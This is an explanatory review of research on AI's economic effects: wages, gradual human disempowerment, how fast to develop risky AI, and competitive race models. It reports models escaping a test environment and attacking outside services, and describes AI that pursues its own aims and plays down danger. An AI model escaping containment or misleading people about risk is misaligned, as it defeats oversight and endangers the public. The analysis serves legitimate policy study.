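Between 1760 and 1840, output per head in Britain increased while real wages barely rose, if at all, a period that economists call the Engels pause. The Industrial Revolution eventually raised living standards enormously, but a typical person born as the new technology took off had stopped working before it benefited people like them.

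Stevenson thinks AI could follow the same path. Serving one more customer costs the owner of a leading model almost nothing, so a few companies could take most of the market and most of the gains long before typical wages rise.

Workers can be better off even when their share of income falls, because the average wage is that share multiplied by output per worker. If labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent while output per worker doubles, the average wage rises by two-thirds. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates the labour share that would maximise wages in each of twelve industrialised economies, and finds that the actual share is higher in all of them. On these estimates, a technology that reduced labour's share would raise wages. But the calculation assumes competitive markets, and might not hold if a few AI companies dominated the economy.

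Wages could also rise for a while and then collapse. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models labour income as the set of tasks that require people shrinks toward nothing. In the model, AI makes people more productive at the remaining tasks, and a more productive economy makes those tasks worth more. But labour income disappears if the set of tasks shrinks faster than these two effects can grow. Rising wages early in automation would therefore be weak evidence of how the process ends.

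Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said their firms had not yet seen much change in employment, but such a survey could miss a change in who gets hired. Young workers are likely to be affected early, because firms can stop recruiting without dismissing anybody and junior staff do a lot of the routine work that AI can do.

A fall in young people's employment could also have causes other than AI. Higher interest rates make companies more cautious about hiring, and companies that hired too many people in a boom may hire few for years afterwards. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by comparing younger and older workers in the same firm, and young workers in jobs that AI can and cannot do. If the same pattern appeared outside the technology industry, it would be harder to blame on that industry's earlier hiring. Even then, firms might be hiring less only temporarily,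 while they find out what AI can do.

### How people could lose influence

Doing necessary work gives people influence as well as income, because they can threaten to stop. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment.

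The argument starts from the claim that these institutions currently serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. People exert some control deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A company that treats its staff badly enough will lose them. A government needs workers who pay taxes, and soldiers and police officers willing to carry out its orders, so even a dictator has to keep many people reasonably content.

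If AI systems can do the work that institutions now rely on people for, people lose some influence as both workers and consumers. Strikes accomplish little when employers can replace strikers with machines, and consumers with less to spend matter less to companies. Some incentives also reward things that are bad for people, such as products that exploit their weaknesses. Human employees may act on these incentives half-heartedly or refuse to, but AI systems might act on them very effectively.

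When people lose influence in one part of society, they become more likely to lose it elsewhere. A company that hardly depends on workers can spend its profits on lobbying for more favourable laws, which increase its profits further. Meanwhile, AI systems produce more and more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions about these changes.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could eventually lose the ability to control resources or affect important decisions. They distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks although they may live comfortably, and absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot secure what they need to survive. Economic growth could hide the first kind for a long time, because people whose living standards are rising have less reason to ask who is in charge.

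Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government does not need its people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, points out that these governments have less incentive to look after their citizens, and predicts the same for governments that depend on taxes from AI companies. The paper goes too far in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens. They are better examples of countries where people have income but little say in how they are governed.

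*Resolving the automation paradox* offers Norway as a counterexample, since it is a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its people. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still depends on its people's work. Its experience suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but we can't infer from it whether they would survive if the state hardly needed its citizens.

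### Replies to the argument

One objection is that people can have economic power without earning wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the argument, points out that if AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could make more systems so easily that competition might push wages down to the cost of running each system. Governments could also tax those wages. And if people still had most of the money, they would decide which films and news services succeeded, even if AI produced all of them.

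This reply does not help people who own very little. The essay accepts that economic power would probably become much more concentrated, and denies only that everyone would lose it. It guesses that, if engineers have solved AI alignment, a future in which all people lose power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That is a serious objection to the idea that humanity as a whole will lose control. But an economy that responded only to a few thousand owners would fail the test of influence almost as badly as one that responded to nobody.

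Taxing AI companies would spread the gains, but it requires a government that is still accountable to people without capital, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would remain so. *Position* therefore recommends passing such taxes before governments lose the incentive to do it.

According to the essay, it is also hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power themselves. Aligned AI could give them truthful advisers who would warn them of the danger. They would be few enough to negotiate, and each would have a reason to keep to an agreement because they would deal with one another repeatedly.

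The essay tries to make the best case for the other side with a scenario in which there are about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that partly pursue their own aims have a competitive advantage. People who use these systems get ahead and come to believe the systems are doing nothing wrong. They prefer AI that plays down the danger, and companies sell it to them. More cautious people use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks. Truthful advice is available, but most people do not want it.

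Handing decisions over to AI might also be good for people. Human leaders are often selfish or incompetent, and the essay argues that refusing to let aligned AI make decisions could be a grave mistake. Whether people would lose anything important depends on why their influence matters. If it matters only because it protects their other interests, a sufficiently reliable AI system could protect those interests instead. If people also have a right to govern themselves, they would lose something important even if the AI made good decisions.

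Even someone who takes the first view should want people to be able to take decisions back, in case the AI systems turn out to be less reliable than they seemed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A society could therefore delegate many decisions to AI without being permanently disempowered, as long as it could still take those decisions back.

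A gradual process also gives people time to notice and resist it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, so that in their account society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they believe is coming, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes a run that makes it fail. Expectations about AI could likewise produce mass movements and political conflict before the technology has changed much. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" and expects it could reverse the trend or send it in a new direction.

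Jedlička relies on historical analogies, which can show that resistance is likely but not that it will succeed. In most of those cases, employers and armies still needed the people resisting them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, resistance would work best early, when AI has replaced little human work and people have the least evidence that anything is wrong.

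## How fast a society should want to go

A company or country that slows down alone may lose to a rival that does not. To measure how much competition changes the pace, we first need to know how fast people would choose to go without it. Economists usually answer by imagining a single planner who decides for everyone and wants their lives to go as well as possible. The planner still faces a hard choice if faster growth could kill everyone.

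### Growth bought with a chance of extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which an economics journal published in 2024, imagines an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. The planner decides how many years, T, to use it. Afterwards the survivors keep the level of consumption they have reached. The planner picks T to maximise

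e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

where δ is the hazard, meaning the rate per year at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already, g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption today, and u is the benefit a person gets from a year of life at a given level of consumption. The first factor is the probability that humanity survives, and the second is how well off the survivors are.

One more year of use raises consumption by g but puts everyone's life at risk with probability δ. The planner should therefore continue until

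value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g / δ

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times the average person's consumption of $40,000. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the planner should continue until that multiple rises from 6 to 10.

How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses the formula

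u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

or ū + log c if γ is 1. This is the same curve as in the social welfare function above, with γ in place of η, but here it describes how willing people are to risk their lives for more consumption. The constant ū is needed because the model sets the value of being dead at zero, so being alive has to be worth more than that.

If γ is 1, the multiple rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches 10. The planner uses the AI for 40 years and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the multiple equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent, so the planner stops after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g / δ falls to 5. The multiple is already above that,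 so the planner never starts, even if γ is 1.

Jones calls the two hazards "completely made up" and chose 10 percent growth as a deliberately generous assumption about AI. That rate is five times the American average of the past 150 years. Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop that might produce such growth is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

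### Longer lives

In a second model, using the AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, and the economy grows by 2 percent a year without it. Jones calculates the highest risk the planner should accept:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
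| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption cannot raise the value of a year of life above ū, so infinite consumption justifies little more risk than fast growth does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that tolerance for risk depends on whether γ is above 1. When it is, the planner in the paper's model accepts very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth.

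The surveys of happiness and income discussed earlier fit a γ of 1. Someone who relied on them alone would accept a 35 percent chance of extinction in exchange for fast growth, and nearly any chance in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds the last result unappealing and prefers a γ above 1. The surveys are also a weak guide here because few respondents consume close to 55 times the American average.

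Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. In the model, AI cuts the yearly chance of an ordinary death from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. A person who wants to stay alive can weigh this gain directly against the chance of dying in a catastrophe. With a γ of 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent.

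Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning further. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as

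(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on how much life AI adds. If it added only 20 years, the same sum would give a threshold of 33 percent.

Both calculations compare using the AI now with never using it. A risk below the threshold would be a poor reason to go ahead today if people could have the same medicine ten years later at half the risk. Jones accepts that waiting may be better while the risk can still be lowered. The medical benefit also favours the dangerous AI only if safer systems could not provide it.

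### Spending to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

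The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. The case also assumes that people care only about their own lives and that γ is 2. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP each year. Jones then varied the inputs in 10 million simulations, with the risk ranging from 0 to 2 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in 65 percent of the simulations. Spending nothing was best in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

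These results are hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. In the main case, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, lowers the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, a benefit worth only $25,000. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, would return about 40 cents each. The model seems to use ten-year periods for spending but single years for the value of life, which would make safety spending look about ten times as worthwhile as it is.

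A higher risk would restore the case for spending. In a survey Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk of extinction at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the same year's GDP would buy $125,000 worth of safety per person. But nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk, and the model assumes that spending never increases it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* notes that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse one another of having increased it.

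### Waiting and learning

Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. When a successful launch would add centuries to people's lives, the time they live while waiting has little value by comparison. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than the percentage of people who die that year. For example, if a year of research cuts the risk from 20 percent to 17 percent, the chance of success rises from 80 percent to 83 percent. That is a relative increase of 3.75 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if less than 3.75 percent of people die that year.

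In Bostrom's results, the planner should launch at once when the risk is low, unless safety research is progressing exceptionally fast. At higher risks, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when research is fairly slow, because fast research soon makes the AI safe, and waiting adds little safety when research is very slow.

The model's delays are probably too short. In the model, everyone has a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, to match the 40 years that people have left on average. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. Most people die late in life, so about a third as many people would die during a delay of a few years as in the model.

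Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the dangerous system, because they can then study the system itself. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the planner should launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, rather than fix a date in advance.

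A planner can also limit which sectors use a new technology while society learns whether it is harmful. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, some sectors might be unable to give the technology up if it proves harmful. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it is safe, so the planner should start with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Adoption is typically slow at first and speeds up later.

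Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A sector that could not give the technology up would then suffer more damage each year, and faster improvement would make the damage grow more quickly. Without regulation, firms adopt at the wrong pace because they do not bear all of the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough.

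If people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it, slow adoption delays that learning. Gans (2024) argues that such learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. The argument works well for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad tax advice, since a few early mistakes would show what needs fixing, but it does not work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it.

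Limits on use also don't prevent accidents during development. Fist and Khan (2026), of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, describe how OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside services, including the software platform Hugging Face. The models had not been released, and no sector of the economy had adopted them yet.

### Risk from having a capability and risk from advancing it

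Jones's first model treats stopping as perfectly safe, but a society that stops still has the dangerous technologies it developed earlier. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) separates two kinds of risk. State risk comes from having a capability, such as the widespread ability to engineer viruses, and lasts as long as the world is in that state. Transition risk comes from developing a new capability, as when a company trains an AI model whose properties nobody yet knows.

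With state risk, going faster can be safer. The chance of survival is e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over time:

H = sum over all levels of technology of (hazard at that level × years spent there)

Suppose a society needs 50 years to pass through a stage with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, after which the danger ends. Its chance of survival is 61 percent. If it moved twice as fast, it would spend 25 years in danger, and its chance of survival would be 78 percent. If it stopped halfway, it would stay in danger, and a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

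This argument requires the danger to end eventually, because otherwise a catastrophe would be inevitable at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest it could end because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard could then rise as technology improves and fall once people can afford to reduce it. Jones starts from the same premise but gives nearly the opposite advice, that people should stop taking the risk as they get richer. Their conclusions differ because Jones's planner can escape the danger by stopping.

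The argument also requires protective technologies to speed up as much as dangerous ones. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, protection improves on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates, and a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero. AI research could easily speed up dangerous technologies more than protective ones. For example, a model might help someone design a virus in a week when a factory still needs months to produce a vaccine.

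Transition risk gives less reason to hurry. If every experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, but never doing the most advanced ones would reduce it. Going faster increases the total risk if risk rises more than in proportion to the number of experiments done at the same time. Suppose one experiment in a year carries a 1 percent risk, but two in the same year together carry 4 percent because nobody has time to learn from the first. Ten experiments would then carry a total hazard of 10 percent over ten years or 20 percent over five. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* considers both kinds of risk and concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and could be high.

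Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the distinction to the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard at any moment is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where h is the state risk at the current level of capability, k is the transition risk per unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A slower company reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but then spends more months there.

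In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64 percent, so slowing down helps a great deal. Starting from full speed, a month of delay lowers the total hazard by about 0.08. But if all the hazard were state risk, equally high at every level, slowing down would only add to the danger. Gan chose these inputs, rather than measuring them, to fit a scenario in which developing AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The model also leaves out any danger after the period ends, including any lasting risk from having the final system.

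### The costs of delay and haste

Delaying AI by one year could result in up to 62 million deaths, if AI would otherwise have immediately stopped people from dying. A 0.75 percent risk of extinction would result in the same number of deaths, on average, among people alive today. By this count, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The real threshold is lower, because AI would not prevent every death, and new treatments need clinical trials and take years to reach most patients.

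Delay also prolongs poverty. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, so Jones expects poor people to accept more danger than rich people for the same percentage rise in consumption. But they might not receive that rise. Jones's planner gives everyone the same share of growth, whereas British workers got little of it during the Engels pause. Caution can also reduce useful innovation. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability.

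Doubling the speed of change may more than double the cost of adjusting to it, since a town can find new work for 100 people far more easily than for 1,000. Suppose that moving n million workers into new jobs in one year costs n² billion dollars. Moving 10 million in one year would cost $100 billion, but moving 2 million a year for five years would cost $20 billion in total.

Haste can also make people less safe. Fist and Khan warn that a rapid acceleration would give people less time to build defences against engineered viruses, and that models could improve faster than companies' methods of monitoring them. Companies also use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so a rapid acceleration could open a large gap in power between a company and the public.

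### Whose lives count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct view. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, while a delay would harm them comparatively little. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this wider perspective, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

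Giving more weight to the future can make Jones's planner either more or less cautious. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7 percent to 3. When AI also halves mortality, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91, because the planner then cares more about the longer lives of all future generations. Lower mortality also makes the population grow faster, since the birth rate is fixed, and the planner counts each additional person as a benefit. The choice is again between now and never. If the planner could get the same longer lives later and more safely, caring about the future would be a reason to wait.

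People may also think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. In Jones's models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, because humanity survives in the second case. They would accept less risk than is optimal in the models.

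Even people who care only about themselves would disagree about timing. Bostrom notes that, other things being equal, people who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. But preferences do not always follow age. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent under present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. A planner who set one speed for everyone would impose a risk of death on some people, or withhold a possible cure from others, without their consent.

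## Why competitors go faster than they would together choose

A company in a race counts mainly its own gains and losses from going faster, whereas a planner would count everyone's. Suppose three companies have equal chances of winning a $90 billion prize, so each can expect $30 billion. One finds a way to speed up that raises its chance of winning from a third to a half. Its expected winnings rise to $45 billion, and the extra $15 billion comes at the expense of the other two. Going faster also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each company $300 billion. The company counts its own expected loss of $3 billion from this added risk, but ignores its rivals' combined expected loss of $6 billion and any harm to the public.

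Speeding up is therefore worth $12 billion to this company, and the other two can make the same calculation. If all three speed up, each is back to a one in three chance of the prize, and the added danger costs each $9 billion. They go too fast partly because the first to arrive wins the prize, and partly because each company bears only some of the danger it adds.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) introduced an influential model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Safety slows it down, so the competitor with the highest value of

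capability − safety

wins the race. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

If two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 both choose full safety, the stronger team wins. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting its safety to 0.7, and the stronger team can regain the lead by cutting its own. If losing is as bad as a disaster, the weaker team will keep cutting until it has almost no safety left. The stronger team can then stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to about 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. A larger gap in capability would let the stronger team win more safely, so close races are the most dangerous.

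*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also considers how market structure affects the race. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

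The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. For example, suppose four firms have equal chances of winning. AGI has a 40 percent chance of going well, which would earn the winner 100, and a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100. Winning is worth 40 − 60 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if one of the four drops out and the others continue at the same level of risk, it can expect −60. If it stays in, it has a one in four chance of winning and can expect −50.

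In an account of the research from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda says that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule for the whole industry would let them slow down without falling behind their competitors. Such a rule might also keep out new competitors, so a company's support for it is weak evidence that it wants to slow down.

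In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI more dangerous only above the critical market size. When there are fewer firms, each can use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, which lowers the risk.

### Putting numbers on the two forces

Gan estimates how much each force contributes in a scenario with three companies. The model covers the same period as the hazard formula in the previous section, ending when AI surpasses human scientists. Each company puts a fixed share of its computing power into making AI more capable and 5 percent into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each company keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three businesses combined.

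A company that arrives early is more likely to win the prize but is not certain to. Its chance is

e^(−κT) ÷ sum of the same expression for all companies

where T is the month in which a company arrives and κ, the Greek letter kappa, measures how much a head start matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075. A company that arrives a year before two level rivals then wins 55 percent of the time.

Suppose the three companies are level and one of them considers taking an extra month. The delay lowers the value of its expected winnings by 0.25 percent because it has to wait for them, and by another 2.5 percent because it becomes less likely to win the prize. In return, a catastrophe becomes less likely. But only one company has slowed down, so the total hazard falls by a third of what it would if all three had. The company will therefore take the extra month only if

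(fall in total hazard if everyone took the month) ÷ 3 > 0.0025 + 0.025

or, equivalently, if a month's delay by everyone would lower the total hazard by at least 0.083.

Under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, all the companies would take the month together. Nobody's chance of winning would change, so the only loss would be the 0.25 percent from waiting. The companies would also get the whole reduction in hazard instead of a third of it. They would agree to slow down until another month lowered the hazard by only 0.0025.

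With N companies, a monthly discount rate of r and a prize that makes up a fraction π of the industry's total value, the fall in hazard that a racing company requires is

r + (N − 1)r + (N − 1)κπ

The first term is the loss from waiting, which is 0.0025 in this scenario. The second is 0.005 and arises because each company counts only its share of the danger. The third, 0.075, comes from the prize. Without the prize, the companies would slow down until a month's delay saved only 0.0075, so the first two terms alone cannot explain the speed assumed in the model.

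Gan also calculates what would happen if one or both forces disappeared:

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company bears all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

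The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own. A share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. The period still ends after 69 months because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by then the companies have about 2,900 times as much as they started with.

More safety work makes the race less dangerous, but the companies respond by going faster. If each company used 25 percent of its computing power for safety, it would raise its research share from 50 to 75 percent, the most the model then allows. The chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if the companies followed a common rule and used the same share of computing power for safety.

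More competitors also speed up the race. Two companies would spend 11 percent of their computing power on research, while four would spend 95 percent, again the most they can. Unlike the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each new company brings its own computing power. In this calculation, a given research share creates the same total danger however many companies there are. If each new company instead added its own danger, the existing ones might slow down, but the total risk would still rise with each added company across the range Gan tried, from one to five.

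### How much the prize explains

How much the prize contributes depends largely on how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. Any other reason for haste therefore looks like an effect of the prize. For example, a company might spend half its computing power on research because it thinks AI is safe, but in the model it would look like a company that knew the danger and was chasing a large prize.

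The prize's share of the added risk also depends on which force we remove first. Together, the two forces raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6 percent to 75 percent. Removing the prize first lowers the chance to 12 percent, which eliminates 91 percent of the 69-point increase. If each company first has to bear all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize after that eliminates only the remaining 39 percent of the increase. The average of the prize's two shares is 65 percent.

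The order in which the forces are considered matters because each makes the other stronger. A company that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including a better chance of the prize. Neither order is more correct, so it would be misleading to say simply that the prize causes 91 percent of the extra risk.

The prize matters less when AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 percent. The prize accounts for 69 percent of the gap if we remove it before the shared danger and 20 percent if we remove it after. The average is 44 percent, so shared danger accounts for more of the gap than the prize does.

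If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and shared danger are enough in the model to push the companies past the assumed 50 percent, so none of the haste can be attributed to the prize. Jones cites median estimates from AI researchers of 5 or 10 percent, which are below this limit. But those researchers were not asked to assume that companies would develop AI at full speed, and Gan reasonably expects the risk to be higher in that case.

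The calculation also fails if the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter period packs the same danger into fewer months, so a company that slows down spends its extra time in greater danger. With a nine-month period, a company whose rivals spent 50 percent on research would do better to either nearly stop or go as fast as possible, so no value of κ would make all three companies settle at 50 percent. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075, all three companies race at the 95 percent limit.

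The same problem arises if more than about 79 percent of the danger is state risk, which comes from having a capability rather than advancing it. It also arises if safety research is so slow that a year's pause at the start would still leave the chance of catastrophe above 49 percent.

The main inputs are again assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three companies come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the size of the prize. The common rule in the model maximises the combined value of the three companies, which makes it different from the planner's choice in the previous section. It leaves out the benefits of AI to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

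### When a worse catastrophe does not deter

We might expect a bad enough catastrophe to frighten every competitor into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not if the competitors share the loss equally. In the model, two countries can each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π, which here stands for the chance that the AGI is safe, it creates something worth V, and the other country gets a share S. With probability 1 − π, the AGI is unsafe and each country loses D. Their expected payoffs are

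leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country decides whether it would rather lead or follow. Leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

which does not depend on D at all. But deploying AGI has a positive expected value for the leader only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose the follower gains nothing from AGI, AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost each country $1,000 billion. A country would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than $11 billion, but it can expect to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than $122 billion. If AGI is worth $100 billion, the leader can expect to lose $20 billion and the follower $100 billion, so each country rushes to deploy first even though it expects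 a loss.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the upper threshold would rise to $1,122 billion and the lower one would stay at $11 billion. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which countries deploy AGI at an expected loss.

Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that does not attack can expect to survive. It expects to suffer the destruction of a nuclear war only if it attacks, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In Tan's model, holding back gives no protection, because the rival's AGI is just as likely to cause a catastrophe.

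A worse catastrophe can even make countries hurry if each trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Leading then has an additional benefit of

D × (own chance of safe AGI − rival's chance of safe AGI)

In the example, a country that put these chances at 90 and 85 percent would value going first at $50 billion. That exceeds the $10 billion cost, so it would deploy even an AGI with no economic value. Two rivals could both reason this way, although at most one could be right.

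The argument depends on what a country expects to happen if it waits. In Tan's model, the rival then deploys AGI immediately, with the same risk. The countries never compare deploying with a future in which neither deploys, or one in which the rival spends another year on safety. If waiting made either future more likely, it would lower the chance of catastrophe, and D would no longer cancel.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice before a race begins. According to Tan, they find that both sides can stably hold back if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the race is already underway, so a country should expect its rival to keep accelerating. Tan's result is therefore best read as applying to a country that is certain its rival will deploy, and it does not justify that certainty.

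### Stopping when the rival can see it

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let competitors respond to each other's decisions and get nearly the opposite result. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed, and each can stop permanently at any time. As a firm advances, it earns more and its rival earns less. Advancing the most capable technology risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped.

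Suppose that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. They may keep going while

percentage rise in profit from advancing alone > hazard

For example, another month of racing might raise a firm's profits by 2 percent if its rival had stopped. If the risk of disaster in that month were 1 percent, the firm would continue. If the risk were 3 percent, it would stop as long as its rival had stopped. Each firm knows this about the other, so either can stop and expect the other to follow. A higher risk of disaster therefore ends the race earlier, whereas in Tan's model a larger loss from a catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy.

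Competition can still take the firms too far. They never stop earlier than a monopolist would, and they may continue until neither would want to advance even if its rival stopped. Until then, each firm may be tempted to advance by profits it would earn only if the other stopped, even though the other is advancing just as quickly.

The result also depends on each firm seeing when its rival stops. If firms find out too slowly, one that stops may lose ground for a long time before its rival responds. Racing forever can then be the best reply to a rival that races forever, and if both do so, disaster eventually becomes certain. The same can happen when firms see each other clearly enough but each suspects that the other will never stop. In the model, all the danger comes from further development. If much of it came from having the technology, stopping would protect the firms less.

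### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

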